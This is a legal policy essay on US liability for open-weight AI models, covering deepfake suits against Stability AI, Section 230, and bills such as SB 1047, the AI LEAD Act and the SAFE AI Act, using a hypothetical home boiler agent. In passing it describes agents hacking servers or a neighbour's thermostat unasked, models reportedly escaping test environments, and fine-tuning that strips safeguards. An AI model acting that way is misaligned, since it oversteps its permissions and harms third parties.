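At least one injury suit names the publisher of an open-weight model as a defendant. Three Tennessee teenagers sued Elon Musk's AI company in March 2026 over sexual images that somebody had made from their photographs. In July their lawyers added two plaintiffs and a defendant, Stability AI, which publishes the Stable Diffusion image models. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that the claims include negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

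Stability AI did not make the app on the perpetrator's phone, but the plaintiffs allege that the app relied on its models, which puts the company in roughly the position of a component supplier. The plaintiffs, represented by Lieff Cabraser, are seeking damages for a nationwide class of people whose childhood photographs were used in apps built on those models.

The argument depends on the history of the releases. According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, a 2023 Stanford study found that the data behind early Stable Diffusion models included child sexual abuse material. The first version came with a classifier to block such images, but other developers could modify the model to bypass it. For version 2, Stability AI filtered sexual content out of the training data. Users complained, and the plaintiffs allege that the company then relaxed the restrictions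 to win them back. Stability AI told Michigan Public that it has implemented robust safeguards and that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong".

If the plaintiffs can prove this history, version 2 is strong evidence that a safer design was feasible. It also weakens the defence that a publisher cannot control what happens after release, because a publisher can filter the training data beforehand. Foreseeability should be easier to prove than in the boiler case, given the public argument about these restrictions.

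Causation may be harder to prove. The first version was already in circulation, and nobody could withdraw it. If the app used that version, restoring the filters in later releases would not have prevented the harm, and the plaintiffs would need to show that the first release was itself careless. The app's developer and the perpetrator also made choices, and the court will have to decide whether those choices break the chain of causation between the release and the harm.

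As of early December 2026, news coverage had reported no ruling on Stability AI's liability. Artists have also sued the company over the same models, but their suit, described in IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024), concerns copyright and so offers little guidance on liability for injuries.

### What carries over from the states' suits against OpenAI

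Eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Florida had already sued on ten counts, including strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, according to the National Law Review. Texas followed in October with a suit under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

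If a court accepts Florida's argument that a chatbot is a product, people injured by open models can cite that ruling. Claims about misleading safety statements also apply to open models, because a company can exaggerate a model's safety on its download page just as it can in an advertisement. An "as is" clause is unlikely to stop a state's suit or a regulator's fine. But consumer protection laws generally apply to trade or commerce, and volunteers can plausibly say they are not engaged in either.

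Complaints about how OpenAI runs its service, such as Florida's criticism of its parental controls and age verification, are much less relevant to the publisher of an open model. A company that hosts a chatbot can check users' ages, read alarming conversations, block accounts and quickly change the model for everybody. A publisher has no such control over weights that people have downloaded. A court could not fault the publisher for ignoring warning signs in a user's messages, as it might fault OpenAI, but it could still ask about testing and safeguards before publication.

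### Why the stray payment is probably lost

Under the economic loss rule, tort law generally does not compensate financial loss without personal injury or property damage. The rule also leaves damage to the defective product itself to contract law. The Supreme Court adopted that part of the rule for maritime cases in *East River Steamship* (1986), where faulty turbines had damaged only themselves and the ships' charterers sued for repair costs and lost income. The Court reasoned that businesses can allocate such losses by contract.

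Under this rule, the user probably cannot recover the stray 8,000 euros through strict liability or negligence. States apply the rule differently and recognise exceptions, such as for fraud and some professional relationships, but no exception clearly covers a home agent.

The files are harder to classify. They belonged to the user and were not part of the model, which favours treating them as other property. But courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose, partly because much of the case law concerns insurance policies that cover only "tangible" property. The injury claim is unaffected, and a jury can add compensation for pain and suffering to the 40,000 euros.

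### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It has protected websites from many suits over their users' posts, but it applies poorly to a downloaded model.

Under Section 230, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information counts as its provider and loses the protection for it. A model composes its own output, so its developer seems at least partly responsible. One commentator told Fortune (2025) that the protection "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content, and noted that Character.AI had not relied on it. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), a federal court in California let claims proceed over advertisements produced with Meta's own AI tools. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think other courts could follow, although Katten's *Kattison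 Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the decision is not binding and came before any findings of fact.

The law firm Crowell & Moring argues for protection, relying on rulings that content-neutral features, such as group recommendations, do not make a website the creator of what its users post. Stability AI could similarly argue that its model is a neutral tool and that the perpetrator supplied the photograph and the instructions. But an image model generates a new picture, rather than passing on an existing post as a recommendation does.

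Another problem for a publisher of weights is that it may not be providing an online service when the model runs on the user's own computer. The boiler claim also does not treat anyone as a speaker, because the user's complaint is about hot water. The repository that hosted the weights has a better defence because someone else uploaded the file.

Even where Section 230 applies, it has become less useful for ending a case early. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts are increasingly reluctant to apply it before trial. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a company denied this immunity cannot appeal immediately. A small publisher may therefore run out of money before it can appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticises the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online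 Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026).

### Code and output as speech

The First Amendment protects computer code to some extent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over publishing encryption programs, the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The order targeted what the program did, which the government has more freedom to regulate than the program's message.

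A damages claim for a scalding also concerns what the model does. Weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code because people do not read them to learn what the developer thinks. The First Amendment defence is strongest if a claimant sues over a research paper or a published training method, where liability would penalise the communication itself. *Winter* would also help the defendant in such a case.

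Publishers may also claim free speech protection for a model's output. In *Garcia*, the court accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbot with video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anything. The issue has come up again in the Florida State litigation, where a widow argues that free speech cannot shield OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The free speech argument is weak for output such as a command to heat water to 80 degrees, whatever courts decide about conversation.

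### Variants A, B and C

The table assumes that the model or app was defective and caused all the losses. The amounts stay in euros for comparison and leave out pain and suffering.

| Variant | Most likely defendant | Main obstacles for the user | Likely recovery in tort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: volunteers to user | The volunteers, for negligence | Proving carelessness; a waiver, if the user accepted the licence | 40,000 euros, perhaps 43,000 |
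| B: volunteers' model in a company's app | The integrator, under strict liability | Showing that the app is a product with a feasible safer design | 40,000 euros, perhaps 43,000 |
| C: company's free weights | The company, under strict liability | Showing that the weights are a product and the release was commercial | 40,000 euros, perhaps 43,000 |

In variant A the user has to prove fault, as in Europe, but has better access to evidence. American courts can order each side to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, which could uncover the volunteers' private test results. Unlike in Germany, a losing claimant does not usually pay the other side's lawyers. Collecting damages from the volunteers may be as hard as in Europe.

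In variant B, the integrator is the natural defendant in both the United States and the EU, and the likely American award is close to the 43,000 euros available under the EU directive. The American user lacks the directive's presumptions of defectiveness but can subpoena the volunteers' training records without suing them. The volunteers are probably not strictly liable because they are not in business, so they rarely need the component-supplier rule. They would need it more if they sold support for the model.

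The outcome of variant C is uncertain in both Europe and the United States. In Europe the dispute is mainly about whether giving the weights away was a commercial activity. An American court would probably find the release commercial and spend more time on whether the weights are a product. If it decides they are not, the user can still sue the company for negligence, and unlike the volunteers in variant A, the company can probably pay.

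## Reading the US bills and new state laws

Congress has enacted none of the federal bills that would change who pays for the boiler accident, so American courts still apply state tort and contract law. A few new state laws already affect such claims, and several federal proposals would affect them much more. The measures differ in whom they make liable and on what standard, whether a contract can disclaim that liability, how they treat people who publish or modify open weights, and how close they are to becoming law. The federal bills have little time left, because any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

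### The 2023 cybersecurity strategy

The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 argued that software makers could use their market position to disclaim all liability by contract, which left them little reason to build secure products. It proposed legislation to make vendors liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions. Companies that followed recognised practices for secure development would have been protected from liability under a safe harbour.

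The legislation was meant to stop publishers "with market power" from fully disclaiming liability. Volunteers have no market power, so their "as is" clauses would have kept whatever effect they have now. A large vendor could presumably still have capped its liability at some amount above zero.

The strategy also proposed that responsibility should not fall on the open-source developer of a component that somebody else builds into a commercial product. This fits variant B, where the integrator would pay and the volunteers would not, but not variant A, which involves no commercial product. The strategy was about security, so it would have mattered if an attacker had taken over the boiler, but not if the agent had misjudged the temperature.

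A strategy has no legal force, and Congress did not pass the legislation. But the idea that liability should fall on whoever can best prevent the harm, and not on the unpaid author of a component, reappears in the debate about AI models.

### SB 1047 and the problem of derivatives

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage.

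This duty extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and copies with limited fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tuned a model became the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than 10 million dollars. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the operations threshold was 30% of the original computation, close to the one-third threshold in the European Commission's guidelines. But the Californian figure was fixed, so for a model trained with 10^27 operations it would have been only 3%.

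Below the threshold, the original developer still had to consider what modifiers might do. Open-source developers objected that nobody can supervise strangers who retrain a model on their own computers. They especially worried about an early rule requiring developers to be able to shut their models down, which is impossible once others have copies. Lawmakers amended the rule to cover only copies the developer controlled.

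The amendment did not remove the difficulty. A developer who knew that cheap fine-tuning could remove a model's safeguards would have had to consider that before releasing the weights, and might have concluded that reasonable care ruled out the release. In the forum discussion *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, one participant objected that an early draft would outlaw open models "at a fairly weak capabilities level". Another replied that this would be good if those models made the listed harms significantly easier to cause. Much of the disagreement was thus about whether open models posed such a danger, as well as how the bill treated them.

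Some critics also objected that compliance might burden small open-source developers more than large closed laboratories, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. The thresholds partly answer this objection, since a small group could not spend $100 million on training. But small groups often build on large companies' open models, and would have suffered if those companies had stopped releasing them.

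The bill would have voided any contract term that waived liability for a breach of its duties, or that shifted this liability to users in exchange for access to the developer's products. The attorney general would have enforced the safety duties, and an "as is" clause could not have protected a developer from that enforcement. The bill would not have given injured people a new right to sue under those duties.

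Gabriel Weil criticised this approach in an earlier commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. Under the draft Weil discussed, a developer faced consequences only if the attorney general could prove that its precautions were inadequate. Weil preferred strict liability because it would lead developers to ask what would make a system safe instead of what would satisfy an official. Weil answers the usual objection, that strict liability discourages innovation, by arguing that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That answer is less convincing for open releases, because a publisher who charges nothing would pay for the harm but collect none of the value that users gain.

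Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. The bill would not have covered the boiler agent in any of the four variants unless its model was extremely large, and even then a scalding would not have counted as a critical harm.

### The AI LEAD Act: product liability for developers

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a general federal law on liability for AI products, the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act* (2025), or AI LEAD Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's page of the same name, developers would be liable for negligent design, including careless selection of data, training, testing or fine-tuning, and for failing to give adequate instructions or warnings. Strict liability would apply to defective systems.

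The bill would treat AI systems as products, which would help the user in variant C. That user's main difficulty under current law is showing that downloaded weights are a product. The company could still argue that weights alone are not a "system". The bill's definition of harm also includes financial injury, so the user could claim the stray payment of 8,000 euros, a loss that American tort law and the EU directive generally do not compensate.

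According to Digital Policy Alert, the Act would also restrict contracts, terms of service and conditions of use that waive or limit rights under it, or that "unreasonably limit liability" for harm caused by an AI system. A licence that excludes all liability is an obvious target. The word "unreasonably" leaves businesses some room to negotiate limits, such as a cap on what a model developer owes an integrator. But a court applying a statute meant to compensate injured people is unlikely to accept a publisher's argument that zero is a reasonable limit for something it gave away.

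Volunteers have more reason to worry about this bill than about any other measure discussed here. LegisTrack's *AI LEAD Act*, an unofficial summary, describes developers as those who "design, code, or substantially modify AI products". That description does not require payment or business activity, and the summary mentions no open-source exemption. If courts applied the description literally, the volunteers in variant A could face strict liability, which they would not face under the American Restatement or the EU directive. They might still persuade a court that a law about products covers only commercial suppliers.

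The small firm in variant D would count as a developer because it retrained the model. The volunteers would too, so the user could sue both and leave them to argue about who introduced the defect.

The bill also covers deployers, whom LegisTrack's summary describes as people who use or operate a product, including licensees. A deployer that substantially modifies or misuses the product faces liability of its own, according to LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2937*. The user in variant A runs the agent under a licence, so they might be liable for a guest's scalding if they had rewritten the boiler controls. Merely installing the agent should not be enough to make them liable.

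LegiPlex reports that the bill would override conflicting state laws but let states keep stronger protections. It has been with the Senate Judiciary Committee since its introduction on 29 September 2025.

### The RISE Act: immunity in exchange for disclosure

The other 2025 bill, by contrast, would give some AI developers immunity from civil liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it as the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act). The immunity would cover errors by an AI product when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client.

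PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists what a developer must do in return for immunity. It must publish and maintain a model card, describing the model and its tests, and a model specification, describing how the model is supposed to behave. It may remove trade secrets only in limited and justified cases. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the model's limitations and the ways it fails. A developer would lose the immunity if it did not update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

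The immunity would not protect the publishers in the four variants because the injured user is a householder. Suppose instead that a licensed engineer used the volunteers' model to work out the heating settings for a client's house, and the model gave a dangerous temperature. The client could sue the engineer for failing to check it, but could not sue the volunteers if they had published the required documents.

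The exemption would bind even a client who had never seen the licence, because it is not a contract term. It depends on disclosure and on who used the model, not on an open licence, so a company that keeps its weights secret can qualify. Volunteers can qualify too, and writing the documents is cheaper than buying insurance. Some will struggle with the model specification, since a group that publishes a raw language model may have no settled view of how the model should behave.

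A firm that retrains a model would presumably need its own documents to be immune, because the original ones no longer describe the model accurately. The original publisher should not lose its immunity because someone else released an undocumented version, but it could have difficulty claiming that immunity if nobody can tell which version the professional used.

Senator Cynthia Lummis denied that her bill creates "blanket immunity" and argued that disclosure lets professionals choose their tools sensibly (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). Professionals would remain responsible for their advice. This arrangement works well when the professional could have noticed the mistake. But if a model misreads a scan in a way that no careful doctor would catch, the doctor was not negligent and the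 developer is immune, so the patient gets no compensation. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 12 June 2025 and has not become law.

### State laws already enacted

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has no exemption for open-source publishers.

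The volunteers in variant A therefore could not argue in a Californian court that the agent alone was to blame because it chose 80 degrees by itself. They could still argue that they had been careful, that the user's own changes caused the accident or that nobody could have foreseen it. AB 316 preserves defences based on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. It creates no new claim and does not affect waivers, so a previously valid "as is" clause remains valid.

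The law probably has little effect in the boiler case, since a defendant who releases a program is not normally excused because it ran without supervision. The law matters more as agents take long sequences of actions that nobody requested. Without it, a defendant might compare the agent to an independent person whose choices break the chain of causation.

Two other state laws regulate the developers of the most advanced models, mainly through safety plans and incident reports. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* calls the penalties in the American laws small. The maximum under SB 53 is one million dollars per violation. The summary also notes that damages would come separately, under existing liability law. A victim might cite a broken safety plan as evidence of carelessness, but neither statute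 provides compensation.

State legislators have written at least one broad open-source exemption, in a different field. A 2025 California law requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and to pass an age range to applications. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) explains that this suited Apple and Microsoft but not Linux, which volunteers often maintain without central user accounts. The law also seemed to make people responsible for code they had merely contributed.

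After open-source groups objected, legislators revised the rules in a 2026 bill, AB 1856. The revision exempts from the duties anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach.

The test is easy to apply because it depends only on the licence. It also suits its purpose, since a decentralised project has no account page where it could ask for a birth date. In a liability law, the same test would exempt the company in variant C along with the volunteers, however much money the company made from the release. Slater would rather match each duty to what a developer knows and controls than exempt open projects from regulation altogether.

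### Proposals for stronger state laws

A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model. The bill would have helped a scalded guest more than the user who installed the agent. It did not pass that year.

The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted bills for state legislators to introduce. Its *Product liability model bill* (2026) says in its findings that developers of the most advanced models "routinely" sign business contracts that disclaim liability and shift it downstream. It also argues that only these developers have access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is safe. This is less true of an open release, because an integrator can test and retrain downloaded weights, although it still lacks the training data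 and the developer's test results.

Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill* (2026) would make a developer strictly liable for all catastrophic harm caused by its advanced model, without proof of a defect. Like AB 316, it rules out the defence that the model "acted on its own". If there are several such developers in the chain, each would owe the victim the full amount and could then recover shares from the others. A developer would remain responsible after publishing the weights. Small publishers are protected mainly by the limit to catastrophic harm, which clearly would not cover a single scalding.

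### The Senate duty-of-care draft and the override of state laws

In September 2026, Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (the senior Democrat in the talks) were negotiating a bill on the most capable models. According to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

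The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By 14 September, the bill still had no published text.

The reports do not mention disclaimers or open weights, but the power to block a release would affect open publishers more than others. A company that hosts its model can withdraw it if a problem appears after launch, so a regulator can allow the launch and watch what happens. Nobody can stop an open-weight model once it is released, which gives a cautious regulator a reason to block the release.

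The draft would also override state AI laws, and the scope of that override matters as much to injured people as the new duty. AB 316 is plainly a state AI law, but a state's general negligence law is not, because it isn't specific to AI. If the override covered only statutes about AI, the user in variant A could still sue for negligence. If it also covered damages claims against AI developers, and only the government could enforce the federal duty, victims would have nobody to sue, even though the industry would be better regulated.

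In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a narrower House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft defines "foundation model" and "material modification", among other terms (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*). In July, seven weeks after the draft appeared, Trahan, Obernolte and four other members introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

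Political support for overriding state laws seems to have weakened since then. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is no longer a formal co-sponsor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count it among three serious bills on advanced AI, none of which overrides stronger state laws. The other two are the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. Their list does not include the senators' duty-of-care draft.

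### The Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking by agents

By 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill on AI agents that break into computers. According to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), the bill would make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

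The existing federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is poorly suited to cases where an AI agent breaks into a server unasked. Its main offences require a person to have gained access knowingly or intentionally, and the agent's operator may not have intended the break-in. The Act allows some victims to claim damages, but it expressly rules out claims for negligent software design. This exclusion in effect exempts software makers, so a bill that makes developers liable for what their agents do would have to override or avoid it.

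An "as is" clause would hardly matter here, because it binds neither the owner of the hacked computer nor a prosecutor.

The bill could considerably change the legal position of open-weight publishers, depending on whom it treats as a developer. A single company often trains the model for a hosted agent, builds the agent and runs it. These roles may be split when the model is open: volunteers may have trained the weights, a firm may have built the agent, and a householder, who seems to be the operator, may be running it. If "developer" includes the volunteers, they could face a criminal investigation over an agent they never saw, although prosecutors would presumably still have to prove some degree of fault.

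The boiler accident does not involve hacking, but if the same agent had broken into a neighbour's thermostat to read the temperature, the neighbour could have relied on the bill.

### Trahan's CLAIM Act

On 7 October 2026 Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill that would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework on catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

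An "as is" clause does not bind third parties, but they still have to prove that the developer owed them a duty and broke it. A bill that made this easier to prove could help them even if it did not mention disclaimers. The scalded guest is clearly a third party, but the host who installed the agent may not be, and might then have to rely on ordinary state law. The guest could then have a better claim than the host, as in Germany.

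Open releases raise the question of whose agent caused the harm. In variant B, the agent is most naturally the integrator's, because the integrator chose the tools it could use and sold it under its own name. In variant A, the volunteers released a working home agent, so it is theirs in an ordinary sense. But a group that published only weights could argue that it had no agent, and that whoever connected the weights to a boiler created one. Making every publisher of weights liable for every agent built on them would be much harsher than the component rule in current American law. The proposal is still a draft.

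### The SAFE AI Act and open weights

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. The discussion draft followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills on advanced AI. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities.

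None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe bans open-weight publishing, although critics say the bill would end it. The bill concerns frontier models, the most advanced ones, and most models on Hugging Face are far less capable. A volunteer group that releases a modest home agent, or a firm that retrains one, should have little to fear from standards written for the leading laboratories.

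The criticism is stronger for open releases of frontier models. An evaluator who tests a hosted model can give the company credit for filters and account checks that stay in place after launch. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove such protections, so the evaluator would reasonably test the model without them. The same model could then pass as a hosted service but fail as a download. An emergency order is also less effective against open weights, since it can close the publisher's download page but cannot recall copies.

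The liability provision may be the greater deterrent. "Unintended actions" describes much of what goes wrong when others adapt a model for purposes its developer never considered. The publisher could still owe damages for old copies long after fixing the fault in its own. Ending the publisher's liability once someone substantially modifies the model, or limiting it to faults present at release, would reduce this exposure. Without such a limit, a company would probably hesitate to publish its best model. The bill could therefore end open publishing of the most capable models without prohibiting it, while leaving most other open models unaffected.

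The sponsors have defended the bill in general terms. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself" and points to models that have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. She describes the emergency power as "targeted" and meant for serious and immediate dangers. Maloy argues that companies ought to show they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used. The announcement does not mention open weights, but Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking comments on the text, which gives open-source groups a chance to ask for a limit on liability for other people's modifications.

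More than 250 organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, had already signed a letter in the summer of 2026 supporting open weights. Slater reports that they asked policymakers for targeted measures against genuine risks instead of sweeping restrictions. The sponsors could argue that a bill confined to frontier models is a targeted measure of this kind.

The bill's emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, when many of today's models will be obsolete.

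### The measures compared

In the table, "not reported" means that published accounts of a proposal do not mention a rule on the point.

| Measure | Who is liable, and on what standard | Contractual disclaimers | Open-weight publishers and modifiers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Cybersecurity Strategy (2023) | Software vendors that fail to take reasonable security precautions | Vendors with market power could not disclaim everything | Spares open-source authors of components in commercial products | Policy document; no legislation followed |
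| California SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of very large models, for failing to take reasonable care against critical harms | Void if they waive or shift liability under the bill | Original developer answers for cheap modifications; expensive ones create a new developer | Vetoed |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Developers, for negligence and strictly for defects; some deployers | Barred if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability | No exemption reported; substantial modifiers count as developers | Senate Judiciary Committee |
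| RISE Act (2025) | Professionals who use AI; developers immune if they disclose enough | Largely unnecessary where the immunity applies | Can qualify on the same terms as others | Senate Commerce Committee |
| California AB 316 (2025) | Creates no new liability; removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously | Unaffected | No exemption; names modifiers | In force |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers of the most advanced models pay penalties, not damages | No effect on penalties | No general exemption for open releases | In force |
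| Senate duty-of-care draft (2026) | Developers of the most capable models; duty to design against catastrophic risks | Not reported | Not reported; government could block a release | Under negotiation in September; no text then published |
| Hawley-Murphy bill (2026) | Operators and developers of agents, civilly and criminally, for hacking | Cannot bind the hacking victim or a prosecutor | Not reported | Introduced in the Senate |
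| CLAIM Act (2026) | Developers whose agents harm others | Do not bind third parties | Not reported | House discussion draft |
| SAFE AI Act (2026) | Frontier developers, for models' unintended actions against third parties | Do not bind third parties | No ban reported; frontier releases need to meet safety standards | House discussion draft |

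## Weighing whether exemptions leave a safety gap or protect research

Volunteers who publish a model are exempt from strict liability in the EU, might face it under the AI LEAD Act, and could gain immunity under the RISE Act by publishing enough documents. Supporters of exemptions think holding these volunteers liable would stop useful releases and prevent few accidents. Opponents think exemptions leave victims without compensation and let companies give away dangerous models without paying for the harm they cause. Both sides have some evidence, but the best study of liability and innovation concerns medical implants. Arguments that apply to hobbyists also often don't apply to large laboratories.

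### Who can prevent an accident most cheaply

Economists who study liability usually start from the idea that somebody should take a precaution if it costs less than the accident it would prevent. The law can encourage this by making the person who could take the precaution most cheaply pay for the accident. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this person the "cheapest cost avoider".

Suppose an integrator sells a boiler app built on model weights released by volunteers, and without a temperature limit the app will cause one injury a year costing 40,000 euros. The integrator knows which boilers the app controls and can add a limit for 2,000 euros. The volunteers would have to test their model with every boiler that anyone might connect to it, which might cost 30,000 euros. Either precaution is worth taking, but the integrator's is far cheaper, so the integrator should bear the loss.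 This difference in cost is a reason to exempt component developers even for someone with no sympathy for volunteers.

The comparison changes if many businesses use the same weights. If 50 integrators each spend 2,000 euros working around one flaw, they spend 100,000 euros in total, more than the 30,000 euros a correction by the publisher would have cost. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, warn that flaws in a few popular base models can spread to many applications, and that a correction helps only if downstream developers adopt it. They also count filtering dangerous material out of the training data among the most durable defences for an open model. Only the publisher can do this, because it has to happen before training.

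In a simple market, it would hardly matter whom the law made liable. Galasso and Luo (2019) explain in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that a supplier that had to pay for accidents would charge its customers more. A publisher that releases a model for free has no price to raise. It also cannot ask the people who download the model to insure it against claims, because it usually doesn't know who they are.

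Galasso and Luo's model of a supplier shows that even a small expected liability can deter a free release. The supplier sells at price p, demand is 1 − p, and each unit sold brings an expected loss of l from lawsuits. Profit is (p − l)(1 − p), which is highest when p = (1 + l)/2. The supplier therefore raises its price as l increases, and leaves the market once l reaches 1 because no price is profitable. A publisher that gives its AI model away charges a price of zero, so its profit is −l, and any expected liability makes the release a loss unless the publisher gains something else from it.

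A company often gains something else from a free release. The company in variant C attracts developers who may later pay for its hosting. Outsiders can rarely tell how much a free release earns, but the company can weigh the expected gain against the expected cost of claims. A volunteer gains reputation or satisfaction, which can't be used to pay a court judgment.

### Why publishers without money are hard to deter

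The threat of a damages claim deters a defendant only up to the amount it can lose. Economists call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". Suppose a volunteer group has 5,000 euros, and its AI agent has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 43,000 euros. A test costing 1,000 euros would remove the risk. The expected harm is 4,300 euros, so the test is worth running. But the group can lose no more than its 5,000 euros, so it expects to pay only 500 euros and saves money by skipping the test. A company with ample funds would expect to pay the full 4,300 euros, so it would run the test.

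Some volunteers could lose their homes if held liable. That risk is large compared with anything they gain from publishing, and their easiest precaution is not to publish. Strict liability could therefore drive away careful people who have assets while having little effect on people who have none. This is good reason to doubt that it would make volunteers' models safer.

The user in variant A has nobody to claim from under strict liability, but a judgment against a group with no money would not compensate that user either. Victims lose most from an exemption when the publisher has money or insurance, and those publishers least need protection.

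Integrators can run out of money too. If a start-up sells a dangerous app and goes bankrupt, making integrators liable does nothing for the people the app injured. Those people will look for a richer defendant further up the supply chain, as American patients did in the 1990s.

### What lawsuits did to medical implants

The jaw implants in the Teflon case against DuPont came from Vitek, the leading American maker in the 1980s. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont's total revenue from these implants was a few thousand dollars. After Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, patients sued DuPont. The 651 lawsuits involved 1,605 recipients and spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

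Suppliers of silicone faced similar suits over breast implants. DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning all stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared being sued. Some suppliers that stayed demanded proof that their customers had enough insurance to cover claims.

Galasso and Luo used these events to measure how liability affects innovation. They compared US patenting in implant technologies with patenting in other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failure of those products could have discouraged research for reasons other than liability. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices.

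The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, which makes the comparison more convincing. American firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers. Galasso and Luo found no significant drop in the number of implant operations, so weak demand is an unlikely explanation, and most of the decline in patenting seems to have come from the loss of materials.

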